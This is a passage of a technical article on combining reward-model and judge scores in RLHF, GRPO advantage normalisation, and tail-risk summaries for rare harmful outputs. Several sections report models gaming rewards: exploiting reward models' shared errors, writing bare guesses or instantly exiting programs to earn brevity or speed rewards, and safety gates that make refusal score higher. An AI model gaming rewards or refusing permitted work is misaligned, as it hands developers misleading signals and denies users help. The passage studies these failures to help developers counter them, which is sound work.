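Disagreement among reward models can't reveal a shared error of this kind. If all five overrate lists by two points, their scores are the same as if lists really were two points better, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can tell the two cases apart. Disagreement can even be lower when the mean score is less reliable. In Afrin and Shihab's model, each error is the sum of a shared part with variance C and an individual part with variance U. For five reward models, the expected disagreement is 0.8U, while the variance of the mean's error is C + U/5.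 If C is 0 and U is 5, the disagreement is 4 and the error variance is 1. If C is 4 and U is 0.5, the disagreement falls to 0.4 but the error variance rises to 4.1.

More recent experiments have mostly confirmed these limits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged solutions to school maths problems, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes". Averaging made the reward smoother than using one evaluator, but with longer training the reward still rose while accuracy fell. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, and the experiment doesn't show how well using the lowest score instead would have worked.

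Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly. Five judges picked the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The mean picked a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement 13 times each, and the best single judge nine times. None of the rules was significantly better than the mean. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed a real difference.

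*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimum across language models, without using reward models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons between answers. The paper's method trains several copies this way on separate parts of the data, corrects their probabilities to make them comparable, and then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any copy assigns to it. To generate an answer, it draws one from a single copy and usually rejects it if another copy assigns it a much lower corrected probability.

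For a finite set of prompts and answers, the method provably produces a model that can compete with any model whose answers the data cover well. It also did better than ordinary DPO in tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. But if all the raters missed a danger, every part of the data has the same gap, and so will every reward model trained on it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers an answer's reward when the answer is unfamiliar. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, which trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on familiar data. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar data. This penalty could catch an odd answer that all the reward models overrate. However, the proof that the method improves on best-of-n sampling applies to a simplified setting that isn't meant to represent real language models.

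### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of a single formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with each reward model's score as one equally likely value. An imaginary adversary then shifts probability towards the low values to make the expected reward as bad as possible, but has to pay for the shift. If p is the original distribution and q is the adversary's, the adversary minimises

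E_q[r] + β × KL(q, p).

E_q[r] is the expected reward under q, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from p. KL(q, p) is the average of log(q/p) under q, and measures how far q has moved from p.

The best choice for the adversary is to make q proportional to p × e^(−r/β), which gives low rewards more weight. Let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) over the reward models. Then log(q/p) is −r/β − log Z, so the cost β × KL(q, p) is −E_q[r] − β log Z. The two E_q[r] terms cancel, leaving −β log Z, or

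soft minimum = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

When β is 1 and the five rewards are 9, 9, 8, 9 and 1, the average of e^(−9), e^(−9), e^(−8), e^(−9) and e^(−1) is 0.0737, so the soft minimum is −log 0.0737, or 2.6. Nearly all of that average comes from the reward of 1.

As β grows, the soft minimum approaches the mean because the adversary barely changes the weights. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest reward, so the soft minimum approaches the ordinary minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the soft minimum is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ set to 1/(2β).

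| β | Weight on the reward of 1 | Soft minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 54% | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1.8 | −2.6 |

The two rules are close at β = 1 only by coincidence. The variance penalty consists of the first two terms of a series for the soft minimum, and adding the next term, which accounts for how lopsided the scores are, would change the result from 2.3 to −5.0. At β = 0.5, the variance penalty gives −2.6, although no reward model gave a score below 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the scores could justify a result below the lowest score.

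Even so, they recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the soft minimum and there are too few scores to estimate lopsidedness. That makes sense if the low score is probably a fault. But when a panel contains one genuine warning, the distribution is lopsided and the normal approximation is least accurate. A variance estimated from only five rewards also has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 when calculating the variance, which would lower the answer's reward from 2.3 to 1.1.

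Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the weight of the KL penalty in training as β, so that developers don't have to choose λ separately. This can make the rule extremely cautious. One experiment by Coste and colleagues combined a KL weight of 0.01 with a λ of 0.1, but the suggested formula would have set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues do allow β to differ between training and the scoring rule, and their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which setting trains the best model.

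The case for caution, and so for giving the fever-medicine answer 2.6, rests on the assumption that training will steer toward the reward models' mistakes. When Hahami and colleagues start instead from a Bayesian calculation without an adversary, they get the same formula with both minus signs removed. That version raises uncertain rewards above the mean and would give the answer 8.6.

### When the low score is wrong

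A low extreme can move the soft minimum much more than a high one. With β at 1, the lone reward of 1 lowers the result from 8.6, the soft minimum of the other four rewards, to 2.6. If the rewards were instead 1, 1, 2, 1 and 9, the lone 9 would raise the result only from 1.2 to 1.4. Even a much higher reward in its place could add no more than log(5/4), or 0.22. The lone reward moves the mean by 1.55 points in both cases.

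Taking the minimum protects against one overgenerous reward model, but it lets one broken or over-strict model set the score. The minimum has the same breakdown point as the mean. If each of five reward models independently gave the lowest possible reward to 1% of good answers by mistake, the minimum would be wrong for 4.9% of them.

An over-strict reward model does more lasting damage. Suppose one gives a 1 to every answer that states a dose for a child. A correct dose might get rewards of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and a wrong one 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. The minimum is 1 for both, so training can't teach the right dose, and the model being trained can only gain by leaving doses out. The soft minimum hardly helps, giving 2.6 for the correct dose and 2.2 for the wrong one, while the mean gives 7.4 and 2.6. A developer could use the second-lowest reward instead, but that would also ignore a pharmacist's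 lone warning.

A reward model can determine the minimum even if it isn't strict. Standard training on comparisons teaches a reward model only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all its rewards for that prompt would fit the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless if each model has a different baseline. If one model's rewards for a prompt are all far below the others', the minimum is always that model's reward. They corrected this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two answers' rewards towards zero.

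Another flaw of the variance penalty is that it also punishes disagreement about how good an answer is. Suppose five reward models all give an ordinary answer a 6, and give an unusual one 10, 10, 6, 6 and 6. No model rates the ordinary answer higher, but with λ at 0.5, the variance penalty gives it 6 and the unusual answer 5.7, so training would favour the ordinary one. In general, raising a reward that is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean lowers the combined reward. The soft minimum never falls when a reward rises, and would give the unusual answer 6.5.

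### Gates for safety and correctness

The five reward models in these examples are all meant to measure the same thing. Developers also combine rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity, and then both the mean and the minimum can fail badly. An alternative is a gate, which cancels the other rewards if an answer fails one chosen criterion. If the pharmacist's check of the dose is a gate, the fever-medicine answer's reward is zero when the dose is wrong and the average of the other four scores, 8.75, when it is correct.

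Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on hard maths problems. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (pieces of words). Their gate was

c × (1 + λb) / (1 + λ),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, and λ here sets the value of brevity. With λ at 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1.

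| Training reward | Problems solved in at least one of four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of the two | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 |

Under the average, the model learned to write a bare guess, because brevity is much easier to achieve than correctness. Suppose careful reasoning takes more than 200 tokens and is right 40% of the time, and a guess is right 5% of the time. Reasoning then scores 0.2 on average and guessing 0.525. The minimum also fails, because it is above zero only for answers that are both correct and short, so long reasoning scores 0 and guessing 0.05. With the gate, reasoning scores 0.2 and guessing 0.05.

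Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that any rule that treats two rewards alike and gives credit for achieving just one of them will steer training towards the easier one. They found the same pattern in programming, where programs earned an extra reward for finishing almost instantly. Averaging the rewards taught a smaller model to write programs that exited at once and solved nothing.

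The gate still reduced accuracy somewhat in the maths test. At λ = 1, a short correct answer earns twice as much as a long one, so shortening an answer raises the expected reward unless it cuts the chance of being right by half or more. The developer must also choose the right criterion for the gate. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, on the theory that rewards with easy shortcuts change it more. This method picked correctness every time, but they acknowledge that a reward can change the model little and still be the wrong goal.

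Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, score each answer in emotional support conversations from 0 to 1 on five qualities. Three measure how well the model understands the images, the user's emotion and the user's situation. The other two measure its choice of support strategy and the quality of its final reply. To gate the reward, they multiply the average of the first three scores by the strategy score and the reply score. An answer with perfect understanding scores but a strategy score of 0 therefore gets a combined reward of 0.

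They compared the rules by applying each one to 1,829 answers and examining the quarter it gave the highest rewards. They counted an answer as a critical failure if its strategy or reply score was in the bottom quarter of all answers. The plain average's top group included 11 critical failures (2.4% of the group), while the top groups for the gate, the minimum and the geometric mean had none. The gate's top group had the highest average strategy and reply scores of the four, and the minimum's scored slightly lower on both than the plain average's.

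The absence of failures with the gate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores that defined a failure were also part of the reward. The 11 failures did, however, score 2.9% to 9.4% lower on three other measures. In a separate training run without the gate, the model's replies were a little worse on most automatic measures of quality.

The gate made a smaller difference when Ren and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, as training does. A critical failure received the strongest encouragement in 14.9% of groups with the average and 11.1% with the gate. Even when all the answers to a prompt are poor, one of them still scores highest.

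A gate for safety can also teach a model to refuse. Refusing is nearly always safe, so if safety replaces c in Li and colleagues' formula and helpfulness replaces b, a refusal scores 0.5. If the model's attempts to help are dangerous 60% of the time, they score at most 0.4 on average, so refusing scores higher. Multiplying safety by helpfulness, as Ren and colleagues do with strategy and reply quality, avoids this because an unhelpful refusal scores zero.

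With either formula, training can exploit the gate's errors. A dose check that catches 80% of wrong doses lets the other 20% through with their full reward. If the missed doses share a feature, such as an unusual unit of measurement, training can make them more frequent.

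## What an extreme reward does to a training update

After a developer combines the graders' scores into one reward per answer, the training algorithm usually rescales the rewards before updating the model. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, a reward of −10 and a reward of −1,000 can therefore have exactly the same effect.

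### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate the expected reward. For each prompt, it works as follows.

1. Sample a group of G answers from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
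5. Raise the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages, and lower it for answers with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage. Stop once a probability has changed by a set proportion.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the question about a toddler's fever medicine. Seven are safe and get a reward of 1, and one gives the adult dose and gets −10. The mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 3.64. Each safe answer therefore has an advantage of 1.375/3.64, or +0.38, and the dangerous one has an advantage of −9.625/3.64, or −2.65.

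If the developer changes the −10 to −1,000, the standard deviation grows in proportion and the advantages stay at +0.38 and −2.65. A reward of 0.9 for a slightly clumsy answer would produce the same advantages. When the other rewards are equal, a lone low reward in a group of G always gets an advantage of −√(G − 1). The same limit keeps sigma clipping from rejecting a score on a small panel. Software that divides by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation gives −2.47 here instead of −2.65. The update therefore reflects that one answer was worse than the rest, but not how much worse.

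Group size matters more than the severity of the failure. A lone failure gets −3.87 in a group of 16 and −7.94 in a group of 64. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes training for AI agents in which the software pooled the rewards for every step of four runs into a single group of up to 200, which raised the ceiling from 1.5 to about 14.

### What happens to the other answers

An extreme reward also changes what the model learns from the rest of the group. Suppose four answers are helpful and get 1, and four are vague and get 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1. If one of the vague answers also gives a dangerous dose and gets −10 instead, the helpful answers' advantages fall to +0.50 and those of the other three vague answers rise to +0.21, so training now encourages those three. The gap between helpful and vague answers has shrunk from 2 to 0.28, and with a reward of −1,000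 it would be 0.003.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) proves that, in any group of three or more answers, the differences between the other answers' advantages approach zero as one reward becomes more extreme. If the −10 is correct, the model still learns to avoid the dangerous answer, but it learns little about what to write instead.

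Researchers have proposed several fixes. The table shows how each one affects the group of four helpful answers, three vague ones and one dangerous one. The figures for the helpful and vague answers assume that the dangerous one gets −10.

| Method | Helpful | Vague | Dangerous, reward −10 | Dangerous, reward −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.21 | −2.62 | −2.65 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 1.75 | 0.75 | −9.25 | −875.5 |
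| Median and MAD | 1 | −1 | −21 | −2,001 |
| Robust centre with bounded differences | 0.94 | −0.65 | −1.79 | −1.80 |
| Rewards clipped at −1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Dropping the answer because judges disagree | 0.93 | −1.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm standardised separately, equal weight | 1.38 | −0.62 | −3.65 | −3.65 |

### Leaving out the division

The simplest way to preserve severity is to skip step 4. A version called Dr. GRPO, short for "Done Right", does this.

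In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested removing the division on an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model's scores. The model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general chat benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. They explain that the division gives every group the same spread, so it magnifies the reward model's small errors when all the answers are about equally good. Removing it made little difference on maths problems, where the rewards were 1 or 0.

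*AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and found a similar loss of magnitude. Dividing by the standard deviation made the model's probabilities too extreme but had no significant effect on how often its top choice was right.

Without the division, though, a mistaken −1,000 also has its full effect, and it pushes every other answer in the group up sharply. Training without the division can also fail in other ways. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the right format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% without the division. None of these experiments included a rare, severe penalty for harm.

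### Using the median as the baseline

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the MAD, the median distance from the median:

A_i = (r_i − median) / (MAD + ε).

Here r_i is an answer's reward, A_i is its advantage, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Kim samples one extra answer to make the group size odd, then leaves the median answer out of the update because its advantage is zero.

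Kim was mainly concerned about unusually high rewards, because in a small group one excellent answer can raise the mean reward above the rewards of decent answers and turn their advantages negative. To test how much such reversals matter, Kim flipped the signs of 5% of the advantages during training, which lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 4%.

With four answers per prompt, the median method raised a small model's accuracy on these problems from 81.3% to 84.0%. Sampling an extra answer but keeping the mean gave 80.4%, so the gain didn't come from the extra answer. With eight answers per prompt, the median method raised accuracy by only 0.07 points. Kim reports a larger gain with two answers, but gives the number of sampled answers as three in one table and four in another.

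The median method preserves severity in the table's example, but its scale is unstable. As with the Hampel rule, the MAD is zero whenever more than half the rewards are equal, which is always the case in a group with an odd number of answers and only two possible rewards. If eight answers get 1 and a ninth gets −10, the ninth has an advantage of −11/ε, or −110,000 when ε is 0.0001. If the ninth were instead a clumsy answer with a reward of 0.9, its advantage would be −1,000, a far heavier penalty than the dangerous answer gets in the table.

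Kim also used the median in Dr. GRPO, without dividing by the MAD. The dangerous answer then gets −11, the clumsy one gets −0.1 and the safe ones get 0. This suits a correct harm penalty better than the other methods here, because it preserves the penalty's severity without affecting the safe answers. With four answers per prompt, it raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.4%, but Kim tested it only on maths and acknowledges that the benefits may not carry over to noisier rewards or to training with several goals.

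### Why a robust centre is not enough

Li, Tian and colleagues show that replacing only the mean with a robust average doesn't solve the problem. The extreme reward still inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other answers.

Their method therefore also limits each reward's distance from the centre. If u is that distance, they replace it with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²).

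The result is close to u when u is small and never exceeds κ in size. The method then divides by the root-mean-square of these bounded distances. It is called "dual-channel" because it also applies a robust average to changes in token probabilities in a separate step.

The reward test used 5,000 groups of 16 saved answers, with one reward in each group shifted by up to 16 times the standard deviation of all the rewards. At the largest shift, ordinary GRPO preserved 3.6% of the differences between the other 15 answers' advantages. Using a robust centre alone preserved 3.5%, although the centre hardly moved. Also bounding the rewards' distances from the centre preserved 52%.

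In training, the full method had a higher average score in all 20 maths comparisons than the GRPO variant it was built on. Li, Tian and colleagues tested the parts separately in one setting. There, the full method raised average accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, but the reward part alone contributed only 1.0 point.

This method isn't designed to restore severity. With κ at 1, the value the researchers used, the dangerous answer among seven equally good ones would again get about −2.65. In the table's example, the method restores most of the gap between helpful and vague answers but weakens the dangerous answer's penalty from −2.62 to −1.79. That trade may be acceptable when a dangerous answer is common enough to be penalized many times, but not when it is rare. The researchers didn't test this. Every extreme reward in their contamination test was noise they had added, so the method scored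 better when those rewards had less influence.

### Clipping the rewards

A developer can also set a floor on rewards before calculating advantages. *LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents, using a reward that can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Replacing every reward below −1 with −1 raised the overall benchmark score from 36.2 to 37.0. The test measured performance on the documents, so it doesn't show how a floor affects penalties for harm.

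In the table's example, a floor at −1 has about the same effect as bounding the distances. It is also easier to understand, because the developer chooses the point at which greater severity no longer lowers the reward. But the floor must be well below the reward for an ordinary bad answer, because if a vague answer already gets −1, a dangerous one can't get less.

A ceiling on rewards doesn't weaken penalties. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested ceilings with PPO, an older training algorithm, and found that lower ceilings reduced reward hacking. This fits the earlier observation that training pushes a model toward answers that reward models overrate. A ceiling without a floor is a sensible choice for a developer worried about both reward hacking and rare harm.

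Clipping the advantages instead may have no effect. *StructReward* (2026) clips them to between −3 and 3, but it uses groups of eight, where no advantage can be larger than 2.65.

### Dropping answers on which judges disagree

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, remove an answer from the update if its judges disagree too much. They measure disagreement as

d = (highest score − lowest score) / (L − 1),

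where L is the number of steps on the scale. If d is above a threshold, they replace the answer's reward with the mean of the rewards they kept, which makes its advantage zero. With a threshold of 0.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, they drop an answer when the scores are more than 1.2 points apart.

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with two AI judges and tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The model scored 0.307 when the judges' ratings were averaged, below the 0.338 from using the better judge alone. Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347. With a different pair of judges and more weight for the more confident judge, it reached 0.364.

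The best threshold is hard to determine. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the model scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should hurt and dropping 5% should help, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gain. On the 132 prompts about medical emergencies, every trained model scored lower than the untrained one, including both models trained with disputed answers dropped.

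If only one judge notices the adult dose, this method discards that judge's warning. The dangerous answer gets an advantage of zero, so training doesn't discourage it. If the other seven answers all have the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. But when a lenient judge raises a dangerous answer's average above the group's mean, the method does keep training from encouraging that answer.

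Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may be excluding cases where one judge correctly flags a safety issue that the others miss. They didn't measure how often this happens, but one of their examples comes close. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The grading criteria required the answer to say that doctors should not, but the model's answer said overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. The DeepSeek model was right under the criteria, and dropping the answer removed the penalty for it.

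The judges also tended to disagree in the same direction. In four training runs with these judges, Liu and colleagues dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score to 99.6% of the dropped answers. Adjusting for each judge's usual severity might therefore have kept many of them in training.

They also tried reusing dropped answers later in training, which brought no improvement. But they re-scored the answers using changes in the model's own probabilities and didn't ask anyone to check which judge was right, so the failure doesn't show that the answers were uninformative.

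### Standardising harm separately

A developer can also standardise harm scores separately from the general reward and combine them afterwards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates separate advantages for the task reward and each safety cost, then adds them using weights adjusted during training.

In the table's example, this keeps the full gap of 2 between helpful and vague answers, because the harm score doesn't affect the standard deviation of the helpfulness scores. It also lets the developer control how much harm counts by changing its weight after standardisation. When seven answers are equally good, multiplying the harm penalty by 100 before standardisation changes nothing, but tripling its weight afterwards changes the harm part of the advantage from −2.65 to −7.94.

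Within the harm score, a lone minor problem still gets the same advantage as a lone fatal one. GDPO also standardises each reward separately, which raised average accuracy in its tool-use experiment from 30.2% with ordinary GRPO to 32.8%. That is some evidence that the approach works with several rewards, but it doesn't show how well it handles rare harm.

### Harm too rare to appear in the group

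No repair can penalise an answer that the model didn't write during training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

where p is the probability that an answer is safe. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, this is only 0.8% for a group of eight and 6.2% for a group of 64. Even odds would take 693 answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues' training runs used 6,400 answers each, so a harm this rare would appear about six times in a whole run.

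The opposite case is no better, because if all eight answers are equally dangerous and all get −10, every advantage is zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) suggests that groups with identical rewards may explain why GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts and began to learn only with 1,000. The paper doesn't report how many such groups there were.

GRPO prevents a developer from making up for a penalty's rarity by increasing its size, because dividing by the group's standard deviation caps the penalty at 2.65 in a group of eight. Without that division, a penalty 1,000 times as large, applied one thousandth as often, could have the same average effect, but the model would learn from a few very large updates. Ordinary GRPO has a milder form of this problem. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), a model's remaining errors get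 larger negative advantages as it improves, but they are so rare that the corrections are sparse and can be unstable.

Methods that preserve rare good answers can weaken the penalty for rare bad ones. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of groups in which most answers succeed, so that training doesn't concentrate on common solutions and lose the rare ones. With eight answers per problem, this raised the share of maths problems that a model could solve at least once in 256 tries from 64.1% to 70.3%. But most answers also succeed in a group with seven good answers and a dangerous one, so the same change would reduce the dangerous answer's penalty.

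Graders' misses weaken the signal further. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are either 1 or 0, grading errors multiply the difference in average reward between good and bad answers by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A grader that misses 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones therefore leaves 28% of the difference. The paper's method estimates the error rates and corrects for them, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in programming. Because it uses only two possible rewards, the method has no information about severity to preserve.

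Choosing prompts that are more likely to produce a rare harm can help more than enlarging the groups. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers overall may occur once in ten answers to certain questions, such as those about doses for small children. A group of eight answers to one of those questions would include the harm 57% of the time.

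## Summaries that keep rare failures visible across many outputs

To compare models or decide whether to release one, a developer combines the scores of many outputs into one figure per model. Averaging these scores can also hide a rare failure, even when every score is correct.

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 outputs from each of two models for harm, from 0 to 10. Model A scores 1.00 every time. Model B scores 0.99 on 999 outputs and 10 on the last, in which it gives a toddler the adult dose. Model B's mean is 0.999, just below Model A's, so the mean ranks Model B as safer even though it gave the dangerous dose. The median and the trimmed mean widen Model B's lead about tenfold because they ignore the 10.

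### Four summaries of the worst outputs

The exceedance rate is the share of outputs that score at or above a threshold. Worst-k is the mean of the k most harmful scores, so the maximum is worst-k with k set to 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean score of the worst outputs, taken as a fixed share of the total, such as 1%. It comes from finance and is also called expected shortfall.

For Model B, worst-10 is (10 + 9 × 0.99)/10, or 1.89. The CVaR at the 1% level is the same, because ten outputs are 1% of 1,000. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a grader wrongly gives one of Model A's outputs a 10, and what happens if the developer tests Model B on 10,000 outputs and finds ten failures.

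| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model A, one false 10 | Model B, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.009 | 0.999 |
| 99th percentile | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Share at 5 or above | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| Worst-10 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 10 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All four tail summaries rank Model B as more harmful, and worst-k does so for any k up to 900. But worst-k and the maximum tend to rise as the test grows, so they are comparable only between models tested on the same number of outputs. If Model B fails once in 1,000 outputs on average, a test of 100 outputs has a 10% chance of finding a failure, and a test of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A developer who tests one model on more outputs than another will probably make that model look worse.

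The exceedance rate and CVaR both stabilize as the test grows, but the exceedance rate counts a 5 and a 10 the same, and CVaR dilutes any failure rarer than the chosen share of worst outputs. This dilution is why Model B's CVaR stays at 1.89, when it would be 10 if computed over the worst 0.1%.

CVaR also needs a careful definition when many scores are tied. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions that agree for smoothly distributed losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. For example, one could average all scores at or above the 99th percentile. Model B's 99th percentile is 0.99, so this would include every output and give the ordinary mean again. The calculation in the table avoids this by averaging exactly 1% of the outputs, using only as many tied scores as needed to reach that share.

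### When some of the extreme scores are errors

One false 10 raises Model A's mean by 0.009, its CVaR by 0.9 and its maximum by 9. On a scale of width W, errors in a share ε of the scores can raise the CVaR of the worst share q by at most εW/q, if ε is smaller than q. For the worst 1%, this limit is 100 times the limit for the mean. If graders wrongly gave a 10 to 1% of harmless outputs, the CVaR of the worst 1% would be about 10 for both models and couldn't be used to compare them.

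The false 10 doesn't change the 99th percentile, but neither does the real one. Financial mathematicians have argued about this trade-off because banks use both percentiles and CVaR to measure risk. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to the classical definition of robustness because it requires a summary to be almost insensitive to the tail, a standard that even the mean fails. They propose measuring degrees of robustness instead, so that users can weigh robustness against sensitivity to large losses. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) notes that even a tiny share of bad data can move measures like CVaR by any amount. On a rating scale, it can move them by at most εW/q.

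The exceedance rate is the easiest of the four to correct. If x is the flagged share, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the earlier formula for a grader's flag rate gives a true share of (x − f)/(s − f). With x at 0.3%, s at 80% and f at 0.1%, the true share is 0.25%. CVaR is harder to correct because the correction also depends on how severe the errors are. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method for controlling the CVaR of human toxicity scores using a biased machine grader, though its tests used another model's scores in place of human ones.

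A tail summary cannot recover a score that the panel's combining rule has already removed. If only one of five graders noticed the adult dose and the developer took the median, the failure could enter Model B's record as another 0.99. The share at 5 or above would then be 0% for both models, and the other five summaries would favour Model B.

### Worst-k scores in benchmarks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, used worst-k to check whether averages hid weaknesses. They tested 26 models and compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the models they were built from. For safety, they measured how often attacks produced a harmful answer across ten tasks on subjects such as self-harm and cybercrime. They compared each model's average over all the tasks with the averages over its worst one, three and five tasks.

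| How they combined the tasks | Safety gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Mean of all tasks | 2.9 |
| Worst-5 | 6.5 |
| Worst-3 | 8.2 |
| Worst-1 | 11.3 |

Reasoning models did worse on average under every summary, but the gap was almost four times as large on the worst task as on the mean.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether individual models changed places, but their results for five of the safety tasks show that some would. Attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded 38.9% of the time on average, compared with 56.2% for GLM-4-Z1-9B, a small open-weight model. The order reverses when the models are ranked by their worst task, because o1 failed 97.1% of the copyright tests, while GLM's highest failure rate was 58.8%, for self-harm.

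That reversal is a poor reason to call GLM safer, because worst-1 gives the same weight to a copyright violation as to encouragement to suicide, and o1 failed only 35.3% of the time on self-harm. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by also having experts choose three especially important tasks for each part of the benchmark before seeing any results. The safety gap on those tasks was 6.1 points.

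These figures average the worst tasks, not the worst outputs. The violence task has 37 prompts, so one catastrophic answer raises its failure rate by 2.7 percentage points, as much as a mildly harmful one does. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses "worst at k" in another sense, to mean the lowest of k scores for repeated answers to the same case. It averages these minimums over 60 cases, so the result can still hide one disastrous case.

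Rankings did change in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), which tested the reliability of eight models. The models had to collect and clean trade records from a data service that often failed. GPT-4o came fifth by mean score but got 0 in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. The test didn't measure harm, but developers face the same problem when they have to choose between a good average and a tolerable worst case.

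### What zero failures can rule out

Sometimes a test finds no failures, and then every tail summary looks perfect. If a model fails at a rate p, the probability of no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a test of 1,000 outputs finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A model that answers a million questions a day could therefore produce 3,000 harmful answers a day and still have a 5% chance of passing the test. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million outputs without a failure.

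The limit applies only to failures that the graders would catch. Under the earlier majority rule, five independent judges detect only 16% of dangers that are hard to see. If a majority flags none of 1,000 outputs, the true rate of these dangers could still be 1.8%. The limit also requires the outputs to be a random sample of what the model will produce in use.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if a harm is rare enough, finding no cases of it in a test of limited size can't provide informative evidence of safety. The rarity threshold depends on the scoring rule, because a stricter judge that flags borderline answers is measuring a more common event. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from AI developers and points out that a reported 0% doesn't establish that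 there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and how it rounded.

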